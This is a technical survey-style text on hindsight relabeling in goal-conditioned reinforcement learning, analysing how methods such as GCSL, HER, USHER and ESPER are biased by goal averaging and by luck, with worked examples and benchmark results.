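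The reweighting always helps because it favors actions that work, but averaging can help or hurt. If the goals require similar actions, pooling the attempts gives the learner more data about each goal. If attempts at different goals pass through different states, there is nothing to average. But if they pass through the same states and require different actions there, the averaged policy is worse than the policies it combines, and the reweighting may not make up for the loss.

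Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, give what may be the simplest example. The agent takes one action and the attempt ends. Action x leads to outcome A 60% of the time and to B the other 40%, while action y does the reverse. The two outcomes are also the two goals, and each is the commanded goal half of the time. The best policy chooses x for A and y for B, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the agent already has this policy and makes 200 attempts:

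| Commanded goal | Action | Ended in A | Ended in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 attempts) | x | 60 | 40 |
| B (100 attempts) | y | 40 | 60 |

After relabeling, the attempts that ended in A are all demonstrations for A. Sixty of them used x and forty used y, so a policy that clones them will choose x for A only 60% of the time. It reaches A with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The same holds for B. One round of GCSL has cut the success rate from 60% to 52%, even though every label is correct. The forty attempts with action y did end in A, but the agent chose y because its goal was B, and the data contains so many of these attempts only because B was a common goal.

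More rounds don't help, because the new policy still uses x and y equally often overall, so the next pool has the same proportions and the success rate stays at 52%. An agent that starts by choosing at random also ends at 52%, two points higher than it began. The error remains even with unlimited data, and when Štrupl and colleagues ran the example with 10,000 attempts in each round, performance changed in the first round and then stayed level apart from sampling noise.

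This example also shows that the floor in the first theorem can rise while the success rate falls. The original policy never chose y for A, so it gave zero probability to forty of the relabeled examples for A, which made its cloning score minus infinity. The cloned policy has a much better score but a lower success rate.

If x always led to A and y always led to B, this problem would not arise. Every attempt that ended in A would have used x, whatever its commanded goal, so relabeling would even correct an agent that sometimes picked the wrong action. In general, if each action has its usual outcome with probability *p*, the best policy succeeds with probability *p* and the cloned one with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

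| Chance of the usual outcome | Best policy | After relabeling and cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The loss is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). It is greatest when *p* is 75% and zero when *p* is 50% or 100%. At 50%, there is no loss because the choice of action makes no difference.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, extended this picture to tasks with many steps. They prove that a family of methods that includes GCSL converges to the best policy in any deterministic world with finitely many states and actions. They also prove that if the world is close enough to deterministic, the success rate stays close to the best possible after any finite number of rounds. To extend this second result to the limit of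 infinitely many rounds, they need extra conditions, such as a single best policy, or a variant that always mixes in some random actions. These results help explain why GCSL does well in robot simulators, where chance plays little part. The method can be unstable away from deterministic worlds, and the paper includes an example in which a tiny change in the world makes the success rate jump.

Eysenbach and colleagues use a different objective, which gives less credit for reaching a goal later. Under this objective, relabeled attempts may not be as good to copy as an expert's, even when each action's outcome is certain. Suppose two actions always lead to the goal, one in a single step and the other in two. If another goal requires the slower action, attempts at that goal will keep adding it to the pool, and the cloned policy will keep using it for both goals.

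They prove that such methods can miss the best policy, can produce a policy worse than the one they started with, and can get worse with every round. In a small navigation problem with two goals, they commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. Cloning learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because most of the pooled actions led toward the common goal. So a designer who rarely commands an important goal may get a poor policy for it, even if the data contains many attempts that reached it.

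### Undoing the average

Eysenbach and colleagues' correction is to divide the average back out. Alongside the usual cloned policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*), they train a second one, π_N(*a* | *s*), which copies the same actions without seeing any goal and so learns the average. The agent then acts according to

new policy ∝ β(*a* | *s*, *g*) · π(*a* | *s*, *g*) / π_N(*a* | *s*)

The ratio of the two cloned policies is proportional to the Q-value, so the agent can use this ratio instead of training a Q-network. The formula multiplies the ratio by the old policy for the same goal, so it doesn't mix in the policies for other goals.

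In the example with x and y, the ratio for goal A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for x and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for y. An agent that always chose x for A will continue to do so and succeed in 60% of attempts. An agent that starts by choosing at random multiplies its odds of choosing x by 1.5 in every round. After ten rounds, it chooses x about 98% of the time and succeeds in 59.7% of attempts.

For longer tasks, the proof needs another change. The Q-values in the ratio describe what happens if the agent continues with the averaged policy, which may be quite different from continuing with the policy for *g*. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore discard a relabeled attempt unless it is almost equally likely under the commanded goal and the new one. The ratio of the two probabilities has to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With this filter, the method converges to within

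2γε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible performance on a scale from 0 to 1, where γ is the discount. With the discount of 0.98 from the original HER experiments, this comes to 4,900ε, so the guarantee is informative only if the filter is extremely strict and rejects nearly all relabeled data. The team left the filter out of their main experiments. The version they tested is therefore not the one they proved to converge, though a separate test on a navigation task found that filtering did no harm.

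On the benchmark tasks from the GCSL paper, the correction gave a median improvement of only 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues suspected that these tasks happened to be easy because their goals and actions were spread so evenly, so they made two uneven versions. In one, the data came from a trained agent that took a random inferior action 95% of the time, and the correction improved the median result by 149%. In the other, they drew goals from a narrower range, such as only half of the possible door angles, and the improvement was 62%. A practical task is more likely to resemble the uneven versions, because people ask a household robot for some things much more often than others.

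If only one goal matters, an easier solution is for the agent to always attempt that goal while collecting data, so there are no policies for other goals to average in. With exact updates, this is guaranteed to lead to the best policy. The advice for hindsight experience replay was the opposite, to vary the goals. Varied goals help a Q-learner explore, but they may leave a learner that clones with a worse policy.

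### Cloning against Q-learning

Ghosh and colleagues had found GCSL better than Q-learning with HER on most of their tasks. Zhang and Stadie repeated the comparison on the same five tasks and came to the opposite conclusion. They also tested whether the two kinds of learning work well together. These are average success rates, in percent, over five training runs:

| Task | GCSL | HER | HER plus cloning | HER plus selective cloning |
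|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 78.3 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 96.3 |
| Spacecraft landing | 50.0 | 50.8 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| Pushing | 44.7 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Door | 19.1 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
| Claw | 16.8 | 20.2 | 16.9 | 27.9 |

HER did better on every task. Its lead was small compared with the variation between runs on the landing and claw tasks, but very large on the door task. The two papers used different versions of Q-learning. Zhang and Stadie's agents chose from a fixed list of actions and derived the policy directly from the Q-values, whereas TD3 trains a separate network to propose actions. Ghosh and colleagues also tried TD3 with a fixed list, which helped only on the door task. The papers also measured success differently, so their disagreement may be due as much to implementation as to any general difference between cloning and Q-learning.

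The third column of results is more informative because its only change is an added cloning term, which lowered the success rate on all five tasks. Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that a relabeled action is certain to be a good choice only when the relabeled goal is the next state. If the goal is further ahead, the action may have been part of a detour. The cloning term then trains the policy to copy the detour, while the Q-values train it to avoid it.

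Their own method copies an action only if the Q-function estimates that it brought the agent closer to the goal by at least a set amount. Otherwise, only the Q-values guide the policy. This gave the best results on every task. So relabeled attempts do contain actions worth copying, but the learner needs some way to identify them, and this method uses the Q-values that GCSL was meant to avoid. GCHR, the 2025 method in the previous section, also gained from combining Q-values with cloning on relabeled data, even though it copied all the actions. Cloning every action therefore doesn't always hurt, though GCHR's result came from different tasks and a different base algorithm.

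### What imitating successes achieves for a single goal

GCSL belongs to a larger group of methods that collect attempts, keep those that succeeded and train the policy to copy them. Developers of language models often do this: they sample many answers to a question, keep the correct ones and train the model on those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what this procedure optimizes when there is one fixed definition of success. If the old policy is π₀, the policy that exactly copies its successes is

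π₊(*a* | *s*) = π₀(*a* | *s*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*)

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance of success after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the chance of success from *s* overall. This is the reweighting step from the previous analysis with no averaging before it.

Russo proves that π₊ is the exact solution to a *trust-region* problem, which means finding the largest improvement available without moving too far from the old policy. The "improvement" is a first-order estimate that ignores how the new policy changes which states the agent visits. The distance between the policies in a given state is the chi-squared divergence:

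χ² = Σ (π₊(*a* | *s*) − π₀(*a* | *s*))² / π₀(*a* | *s*)

The division by π₀ heavily penalizes giving much probability to an action that the old policy rarely took. In most trust-region methods the programmer chooses the maximum distance, but here it depends on the data, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of *Q* across the old policy's actions, divided by *V*², and it is large when the choice of action greatly affects the chance of success.

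In every state, the distance between the policies equals the action-influence, and both equal the relative improvement from switching to the new policy for one step. The x and y example illustrates this when A is the only goal and the agent begins by choosing at random. The chances of success are 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5, so the action-influence is (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04. Copying the successes moves the policy from 50–50 to 60–40, a chi-squared distance of 0.04. The success rate rises from 50% to 52%, a relative improvement of 4%.

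Exact copying of successes therefore never makes a policy worse when there is a single goal. It can fail only by hardly changing the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the policy starts by choosing each equally often, one round of copying raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to the best policy. A developer can detect this failure without new trials by measuring how much the policy changed.

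Russo left open whether repeated rounds eventually reach the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that they do for a broad class of problems. The best policy here can include only actions the first policy sometimes took, because an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They credit earlier work on reward-weighted regression, an equivalent method, with a similar convergence result under somewhat different assumptions. Their main addition is a limit on how many rounds it takes.

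For single-step tasks, getting within ε of the best success rate takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. That number grows slowly as ε shrinks, but it also depends on how much better the best action is than the second best. With A as the only goal, an agent that starts by choosing x and y equally often needs eight rounds to choose x at least 95% of the time. In Russo's example, where the two actions are almost equally good, it needs 148. For longer tasks with a discount, Brun and Sun's limit is on the order of 1/ε^*p* rounds, where *p* is more than 1 and can be very large. Standard methods that compute the best policy from a known model of the world need only about log(1/ε). These limits describe the worst case, so typical problems may take fewer rounds. Brun and Sun see some benefit in the slowness, since a policy that changes gradually is more stable and keeps trying a range of actions.

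### Which guarantees survive with many goals

These results are consistent with the example in which copying successes lowered the success rate from 60% to 52%, because relabeling changes the policy that the learner starts from. When the learner pools attempts at A and B and discards the commanded goals, the old policy in Russo's formula is the pooled one, which chooses x and y equally often. The pooled policy reaches A 50% of the time and the cloned policy reaches it 52% of the time, so cloning improves on the pooled policy, as the theorem requires. But the agent had used a separate policy for each goal, and those policies succeeded 60% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues had already proved that the cloned policy is at least as good as the pooled one, and described this as an apples-to-oranges comparison.

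The convergence result fails to carry over for the same reason. With A as the only goal, each round starts from the policy that the last round produced, so the odds of choosing x grow by half every time. With two goals and relabeling, pooling resets the odds to even at the start of each round, so the agent repeats the same two-point gain without improving further. The warning sign also disappears, because in the harmful case the policy for A changes greatly for the worse, from always choosing x to choosing it 60% of the time.

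One way to keep the guarantees is to treat each goal as a separate problem and copy only the attempts that reached their commanded goal. In the example, this leaves sixty attempts with x for goal A and sixty with y for goal B, and copying them preserves the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues point out that with this restriction, the method is a form of reward-weighted regression, which is known to converge. But the restriction discards every failed attempt, so a robot that has never put a mug on the shelf would have no examples of that task to learn from.

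The correction by Eysenbach and colleagues keeps the failed attempts, but using it requires knowing how the old policy acted for each commanded goal. An agent that collected its own data can look this up because it still has the policy. For human demonstrations, someone would have to record what each person was trying to do and estimate how people act when pursuing that goal.

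## What does relabeling teach when an outcome was due to luck?

Hindsight experience replay (HER) learns Q-values, so it avoids the averaging problem that affects cloning. But when chance affects outcomes, it overestimates an action's chance of success, because it picks the new goal after seeing where the attempt ended. A relabeled goal appears only with attempts that reached it. When the same action misses that goal through bad luck, most copies of the attempt get some other label. Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias. The more common name is *hindsight bias*, which Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, took from psychology, where it means the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

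### A shortcut across a ditch

Suppose a robot has to reach a place G on the far side of a ditch. It can jump, which takes one step and works 25% of the time. If the jump fails, the robot falls into the ditch and stays there. It can also go over a bridge, which always works but takes five more steps than the jump. The reward is 1 for reaching G and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 0.9. The jump is worth 0.25 and the bridge is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the robot should take the bridge.

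Now suppose that G is always the commanded goal, and that the program replaces the goal in a random four fifths of the stored records with the final state of the attempt. The learner keeps a table of Q-values and has unlimited data on both routes. Out of every 100 records of a jump, it stores these:

| Where the jump ended | Records | Stored with goal G | Stored with goal "ditch" |
|---|---|---|---|
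| G | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Ditch | 75 | 15 | 60 |

Of the 40 jumps with G as their goal, 25 succeeded, so the learner values the jump at 25/40 = 0.625. The bridge's value stays at 0.59 because every trip over it ends in G, so relabeling changes nothing. The learner therefore chooses the jump and reaches G only a quarter of the time, although the bridge would take it there every time.

All the labels are true. The 60 relabeled failures really did end in the ditch, and they would be good examples for a robot that wanted to get there. The trouble is that they are missing from the records for G, and collecting more data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. If the action succeeds with probability *p* and a share *c* of records keep the commanded goal, the learner's estimate is

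*p* / (*p* + *c*(1 − *p*))

This equals *p* only when *c* is 1 or *p* is 0 or 1. With eight relabeled copies for each original, *c* is one ninth and the jump appears to work 75% of the time. With no originals, it appears to work every time. When *c* is one fifth, as in the table, the learner wrongly prefers any jump that works between about 22% and 59% of the time. Rewards of −1 and 0 lead to the same mistake if the robot keeps losing a point per step in the ditch. The jump then gets an estimated value of −3.75 and the bridge −4.10, but the jump's true value is −7.5.

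Schramm and colleagues tested a similar problem on a grid, where the short path crossed an area that stopped the robot 75% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the robot trained with HER took the short path, while the one trained with ordinary Q-learning took the longer, safe one.

### No chance at all, and nothing but chance

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved one theorem in HER's favor and one against it. The favorable theorem shows that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning in deterministic worlds where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. On average, its updates move the Q-values toward the correct target and leave them unchanged once they are correct. An action in such a world has only one possible result, so knowing which goal the program later picked reveals nothing about the next state. Relabeling only affects how often the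 learner trains on each combination of state, action and goal. Many simulated robot tasks are deterministic, which helps explain why HER does well on them.

The other theorem applies to any world with finitely many states, once it is given an extra action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, from every state where the agent is not yet frozen. Blier and Ollivier found that HER learned to choose this action every time.

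This bias can be much larger than in the ditch example. Suppose there are 100 states, each commanded as the goal equally often, and the agent tries the random jump equally often for each goal. The true chance of landing on a given goal is 1%. If four fifths of the records are relabeled, 80% of the jumps labeled with that goal got the label because they landed there. The other 20% had it as their commanded goal, and 1% of those succeeded. The estimated chance of success is therefore 80.2%. With a million states, the estimate would still be about 80%, but the true chance would be one in a million.

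Blier and Ollivier also proposed a learner that draws its goals independently of what happened. The agent will almost never hit such a goal exactly, so they calculate the reward's average contribution instead of waiting to observe it. Each update raises the value of the goal the agent currently occupies, then does an ordinary Q-learning update for the independent goal. The method is unbiased even when outcomes depend on chance, but its estimates are noisier than HER's, and it is less efficient than HER in deterministic environments.

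### Weighting the failures back in

Schramm and colleagues designed USHER to remove the bias while keeping HER's choice of goals. It first separates two roles that a goal normally plays. The policy's goal, *g*_π, determines how the agent acts, and the reward's goal, *g*_r, determines when it earns a reward. Relabeling changes only *g*_r. The Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*_r, *g*_π), is the expected discounted reward for *g*_r if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts to reach *g*_π.

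With the two goals separated, they could write down the bias exactly. Let *T* be the number of steps left, *s*′ the next state and *a*′ the action that the policy takes there. Then

*f*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *g*_r, *g*_π, *T*) = *f*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *f*(*g*_r | *s*′, *a*′, *g*_π, *T* − 1) / *f*(*g*_r | *s*, *a*, *g*_π, *T*)

where *f* stands for a probability or a density. The left side is how often *s*′ follows the action in records labeled *g*_r, and the first term on the right is how often it follows in reality. The remaining ratio measures how much landing in *s*′ changed the chance that the program would choose *g*_r as the label. This is Bayes' rule.

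In the ditch example, every jump that landed at G is labeled G, and so are 20% of those that landed in the ditch. Together they make up 40% of all jumps. The ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a success and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for a failure. Successes therefore make up 62.5% of the records for G instead of 25%, and failures 37.5% instead of 75%. In a deterministic world the ratio is always 1, consistent with the first theorem.

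Bias-Corrected HER, a 2021 method, also tried to calculate a correction, but Schramm and colleagues believe its derivation is wrong. The derivation assumes that the next state doesn't depend on the goal once the state and action are known. This is true for a commanded goal, which someone set before the attempt, and it is why each recorded step remains a valid sample of how the world behaves. But the assumption is false for a goal the program picked from what happened afterward.

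To undo the bias, a learner could divide each record's weight by the ratio. In the example, the 25 successes would each count 0.4 times and the 15 failures twice, which gives 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25, the correct value. But this works only if some failures still carry the label. If every record were relabeled, no failed jump would have G as its goal, and no weight could bring the failures back. USHER therefore draws a small share α of its goals at random from all possible goals, whatever the outcome, and gives each record the weight

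*W* = *f*(*g*_r | *s*, *a*, *g*_π, *T*) / [α · *f*(*g*_r | *s*, *a*, *g*_π, *T*) + (1 − α) · *f*(*g*_r | *s*′, *a*′, *g*_π, *T* − 1)]

This weight is at most 1/α. The probabilities *f* are unknown, so the network has a second output that estimates them. With *T* steps left, the program picks the next state as the hindsight goal with probability 1/*T*, and otherwise picks a later one. The network can therefore learn *f* one step at a time, much as it learns Q-values.

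Schramm and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate is unbiased, given enough data. To keep it stable, they limited the weights to between 1/(1 + *c*) and 1 + *c*, where *c* is now a setting of the program. Performance was best with *c* at about 0.3, which allows weights only from 0.77 to 1.3, while the ditch example needs 0.4 and 2. With those limits, the estimate for the jump would fall from 0.625 to about 0.50, which is still twice the true value but low enough for the learner to choose the bridge. Xu and colleagues made a similar compromise when they relabeled robots' instructions. The exact correction for their data multiplies together one ratio for each step of an attempt. They instead corrected each step separately, which made the estimates much steadier but added a small bias.

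### How USHER did in tests

In these tests, chance could spoil an attempt:

| Test | Role of chance | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random jump, then freeze | The jump lands anywhere | Always jumps and fails | Learns a successful policy |
| Car at a traffic light | The starting color is random | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Throwing a ball at a target | Wind blows half of the time | 55% success | 75% success |
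| Wheeled robot, simulated | An obstacle may block the short path | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Wheeled robot, real | The same | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

When the path was blocked, the robot trained with HER repeatedly drove into the obstacle, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and then went around. The real robot was tested on ten goals, which are too few to establish a difference. It also replayed actions planned in simulation, so it could not react to errors. The simulated results are stronger evidence. USHER also matched HER on three deterministic tasks with a robot arm, so the weights don't seem to slow learning when there is no bias to remove. But each USHER update required about 2.5 times as many network evaluations.

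The ball-throwing test doesn't quite meet the proof's assumption that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, because the program set the wind once per attempt and the state didn't include it. USHER underestimated its reward there, probably for this reason, although it still did better than HER. A household robot will rarely have all the relevant information either.

### When the commanded goal is a single point

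The bias is worse in the ditch example because a lucky attempt can land on exactly the commanded goal. If the goal is a precise point on a table, that essentially never happens, since a puck that stops a millimeter away gets a slightly different label. Records in which *g*_r and *g*_π are identical then come only from copies that kept their original goal, and those copies include failures in the right proportion.

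Schramm and colleagues proved that in such a continuous goal space, the target for *Q* is correct wherever the two goals coincide, even without weights. The policy needs only those values, so in theory separating the goals would be enough. An ordinary HER network takes just one goal as input, so it combines relabeled and original records for the same point, and this guarantee does not apply to it.

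A neural network may still inherit the bias because it generalizes between similar goals. The records for a relabeled goal one millimeter from the commanded goal contain too few failures, and training on them also raises the network's estimate for the commanded goal. The correct values may also jump where the two goals coincide, and networks represent such jumps poorly. Schramm and colleagues warn that the bias could persist until the agent has collected an unacceptably large amount of data.

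### A simpler fix for a different problem

ARCHER is an earlier and much simpler method. Lanka and Wu had noticed that relabeling assumes the policy would have taken the same actions for the new goal, which is often unlikely. They called the result hindsight bias, but its cause is a mismatch between policies, which can occur even when outcomes don't depend on chance. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) uses "hindsight bias" only for the effect of chance and calls the effect of data from another policy "off-policy bias". It tests only in deterministic environments so that hindsight bias can't interfere with its study of off-policy bias.

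ARCHER multiplies the rewards so that relabeled records always get more than original ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, a relabeled success might get 2. With rewards of −1 and 0, a relabeled step might get −0.5 instead of −1. Lanka and Wu tested this on two simulated tasks, an arm reaching for a target and an arm flicking a spinner into position. ARCHER learned faster than HER with several kinds of reward, though HER eventually caught up in some runs. Reversing the multipliers made learning slower. Chance plays little part in such simulators, so the speedup probably didn't come from correcting for luck.

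The ditch example suggests that ARCHER doesn't dependably correct for luck. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the values of the jump and the bridge by the same factor, so the learner still jumps. With rewards of −1 and 0 and relabeled penalties halved, the bridge improves to about −2.5 while the jump stays at −3.75, so the learner switches to the bridge. The odds of falling into the ditch are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on how the programmer wrote the reward.

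### Policies that aim for a high score

Methods such as Decision Transformer are closely related to relabeling, but they use an attempt's *return*, its total reward, as the goal. They train a network to predict each action from the situation and the return the attempt went on to earn. A user then asks for a high return, and the network produces the actions that usually came before one. This training treats every attempt as a demonstration of how to earn its return, whether the return came from skill or luck.

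Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a small gambling task. The agent has one move and three options, and the data contains each of them equally often. One option always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. If the user asks for a return of 1, two thirds of the matching attempts chose the sure payment and one third chose the losing gamble. A policy that copies them earns

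(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although a return of 1 was available every time. More data would not change this. When the team trained Decision Transformer on the task, its best average was −0.02.

This is consistent with Russo's theorem that copying successes never makes a policy worse when there is a single goal. The copied policy did improve at the goal it was given, since its chance of earning exactly 1 rose from 50% to 83%. Russo attributes such failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and what the designer cares about, which here is the average return.

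To make the mismatch measurable, Russo compares two ways of turning returns between 0 and 1 into successes and failures. A faithful one counts an attempt as a success with probability equal to its return, and this preserves the guarantee of improvement. The more common way is to count every attempt above some threshold. The gain from the threshold, relative to the gain from the faithful labels, is

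√(*I*_threshold / *I*_faithful) × correlation

Each *I* is the action-influence, which measures how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success. The correlation is between how good the actions look under the two definitions. A threshold can therefore help if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order.

Russo's example has 100 slot machines. One reliably pays close to 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but mostly amounts near 0 or near 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good machine succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so copying the successes works well. With a threshold of 0.99, the good machine succeeds less than 2% of the time and a volatile one about 6%, so copying the successes teaches the policy to avoid the best machine. Asking for an exceptional score can teach a system to choose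 the options whose payoffs vary most, even if they pay less on average.

In longer tasks, luck also affects which situations the agent learns about. Russo points out that a policy can imitate the actions in successful attempts but "cannot re-create the luck" that helped them succeed, so it will reach situations that are rare in its training data. This problem doesn't arise when each action has a fixed result, as when a language model adds a word to a text.

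### Goals that don't depend on luck

Paster and colleagues proved when copying can reach a goal reliably. They assume unlimited data, a policy that matches the data exactly and a goal that some recorded attempts achieved. The policy achieves the goal every time if and only if, at every step,

*p*(next state | history) = *p*(next state | history, goal achieved)

In other words, knowing that an attempt reached the goal must give no information about how the world responded to its actions. USHER's ratio equals 1 under essentially the same condition. A goal defined by a final state or a total return often doesn't meet this condition, because both can depend on luck.

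Štrupl and colleagues reached a related result in 2022 for upside-down reinforcement learning, a family of methods whose commands can specify a return as well as a place. They showed that the policy can't converge to the best one if, in some state with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. This is a separate fault, caused by averaging over goals, but it also depends on chance. The original proposal for upside-down reinforcement learning reserved this training procedure for deterministic worlds, but later versions applied it more widely.

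The remedy from Paster and colleagues, called ESPER, changes the label so that it describes the agent's behavior and not its luck. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the attempts into groups, while a second tries to predict each next state from the history and the group. Training penalizes the first network whenever its groups help the second one predict.
2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
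3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the group's average return.

In the gambling task, each group could contain the attempts that chose the same option. A lucky gamble is then labeled −2.5 instead of 1, and a request for 1 matches only the sure payment. ESPER earned the maximum of 1 on this task. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won about 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer and 70% for a strong method based on Q-values. Giving Decision Transformer twenty times as much data on 2048 didn't improve its results.

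ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and training its two opposed networks can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns. An average return is still a useful target, but it is less clear what goal an average of several final positions or camera images would represent.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) addresses a related gap in goal-conditioned supervised learning, which ignores the commanded goal during training. Its method also treats a miss as evidence against using the actions that led to it when pursuing the commanded goal.

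### Lucky paths in a fixed data set

Much recent work trains agents *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, so an agent can't try a shortcut and find out that it's unreliable. According to *GTRL* (2026), methods for handling chance in this setting either change the relabeled data, as USHER does, or change the measure of distance that the learner estimates.

A common test is a maze with two "black holes" that send the agent to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end, which, as *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) explains, penalizes an agent that counts on being lucky. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *path mirage* for a route that looks reliable because a few recorded attempts got through by luck. They compared their own planner with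 seven earlier methods. These are success rates, in percent, for a simulated four-legged robot:

| Recordings | HIQL, the method they built on | Best of the seven earlier methods | Their planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips to a goal | 42 | 53 | 90 |
| Short fragments of trips | 36 | 39 | 92 |
| Very noisy exploration | 34 | 53 | 93 |

To isolate the effect of chance, one experiment varied only the number of black holes, from zero to four. With recordings of long trips, HIQL did well without black holes and much worse as their number grew, while the new planner's performance hardly declined.

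Relabeling is probably not the only reason the earlier methods fail. HIQL learns the value of a state without considering which action led there, and its training gives extra weight to better-than-expected outcomes, so it can't distinguish a good choice from a lucky result. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this kind of value function is biased toward optimism when outcomes depend partly on chance. Even a perfect correction for hindsight bias might therefore leave some of the error.

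The planner from Bae and colleagues uses a network to forecast the next five steps from each recorded state, then picks landmarks from among the states with the most uncertain forecasts. For each landmark, it finds all the regions that recorded attempts reached from there. The penalty for traveling to the landmark depends on how far every one of those regions is from the goal. If the agent can't reach the goal from even one of them, the penalty is infinite and the planner drops the connection. A policy trained on short stretches of the recordings then moves the agent from one landmark to the next.

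The cost rule matters most. When Bae and colleagues replaced it with ordinary distance estimates, average success on the first two kinds of recordings fell from 91% to 44%. Choosing landmarks at random lowered it only to 69%.

An infinite cost is also a very cautious way to handle risk. In the ditch example, the planner would correctly choose the bridge over a jump that works 25% of the time. But it would also reject a jump that works 99% of the time if the recordings included a single fall, even though that jump would be worth 0.99 and the bridge only 0.59.

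## Which goal should a missed attempt be given?

Even when luck plays no part, an attempt satisfies many goals, and a relabeler has to choose among them. A programmer makes the first part of this choice before training begins, by writing the goal map.

### The mug and the vase

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a marked spot on a shelf. It puts the mug slightly to the left of the mark, and on the way its elbow knocks a vase to the floor. If the goal map returns only the mug's position, the relabeled record counts as a full success at placing the mug where it ended up. A learner that clones the attempt will copy the elbow movement too. A Q-learner with a reward of −1 per step compares routes only by their length, so it will learn to take the path through the vase if that path is one step shorter.

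A programmer could instead make the goal specify the whole state. The relabeled goal is then "mug on the left-hand spot, vase in pieces, arm in this posture", and the recorded attempt shows how to reach it. A user can now ask for an intact vase, but must also specify the arm's posture and every other detail. An attempt that gets the mug and the vase right but leaves the elbow at the wrong angle counts as a failure.

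Hindsight experience replay (HER) originally used goals that specified only the object. Benchmarks for learning from fixed recordings often use the whole state as the goal, because then nobody has to decide which parts of it matter. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares argue in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) that this makes many robot tasks needlessly hard, and they propose deciding which parts matter after training.

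### Letting the user pick the variables

Their method, goal-set hindsight relabeling (GS-HER), starts from the observation that an attempt that reaches a state also reaches every set of states that contains it. The attempt with the vase shows how to get the mug to the left-hand spot, how to get the arm into its final posture, and how to do both. GS-HER therefore pairs each goal state *g* with a *query*, a list *q* of zeros and ones with one entry for each variable in the state. A 1 means that the variable has to match. If *n* variables have a 1, the distance between a state *s* and the goal is

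*d* = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ *q*ᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)²

and the state counts as a success if *d* is below a small tolerance. A query with a 1 everywhere gives the whole-state goal, and a query with ones only for the mug's position gives the mug-only goal.

During training, the program picks a goal state as the underlying method normally would. It then draws a random query that selects some or all of the goal's variables, recomputes success for those variables and replaces the others with placeholders. The network also receives the query, so one network learns many definitions of success. The default version draws queries without using the variables' meanings. A query may select all the variables, a random subset or a run of neighboring entries.

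Vélez García and colleagues tested this with five learning methods on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks with fixed recordings. They compared it with whole-state goals and with an "oracle" that trained only on the variables in the official test of success. Averaging their results over the five methods gives these success rates, in percent:

| Task | Whole state | GS-HER | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
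| Moving one cube | 32.4 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Moving one cube, noisy recordings | 56.6 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| Moving two cubes | 2.2 | 33.2 | 37.0 |
| Moving two cubes, noisy recordings | 9.8 | 28.4 | 39.4 |
| Scene with several objects | 21.6 | 35.8 | 43.2 |
| Steering a point through mazes | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 55.4 | 49.8 | 80.0 |

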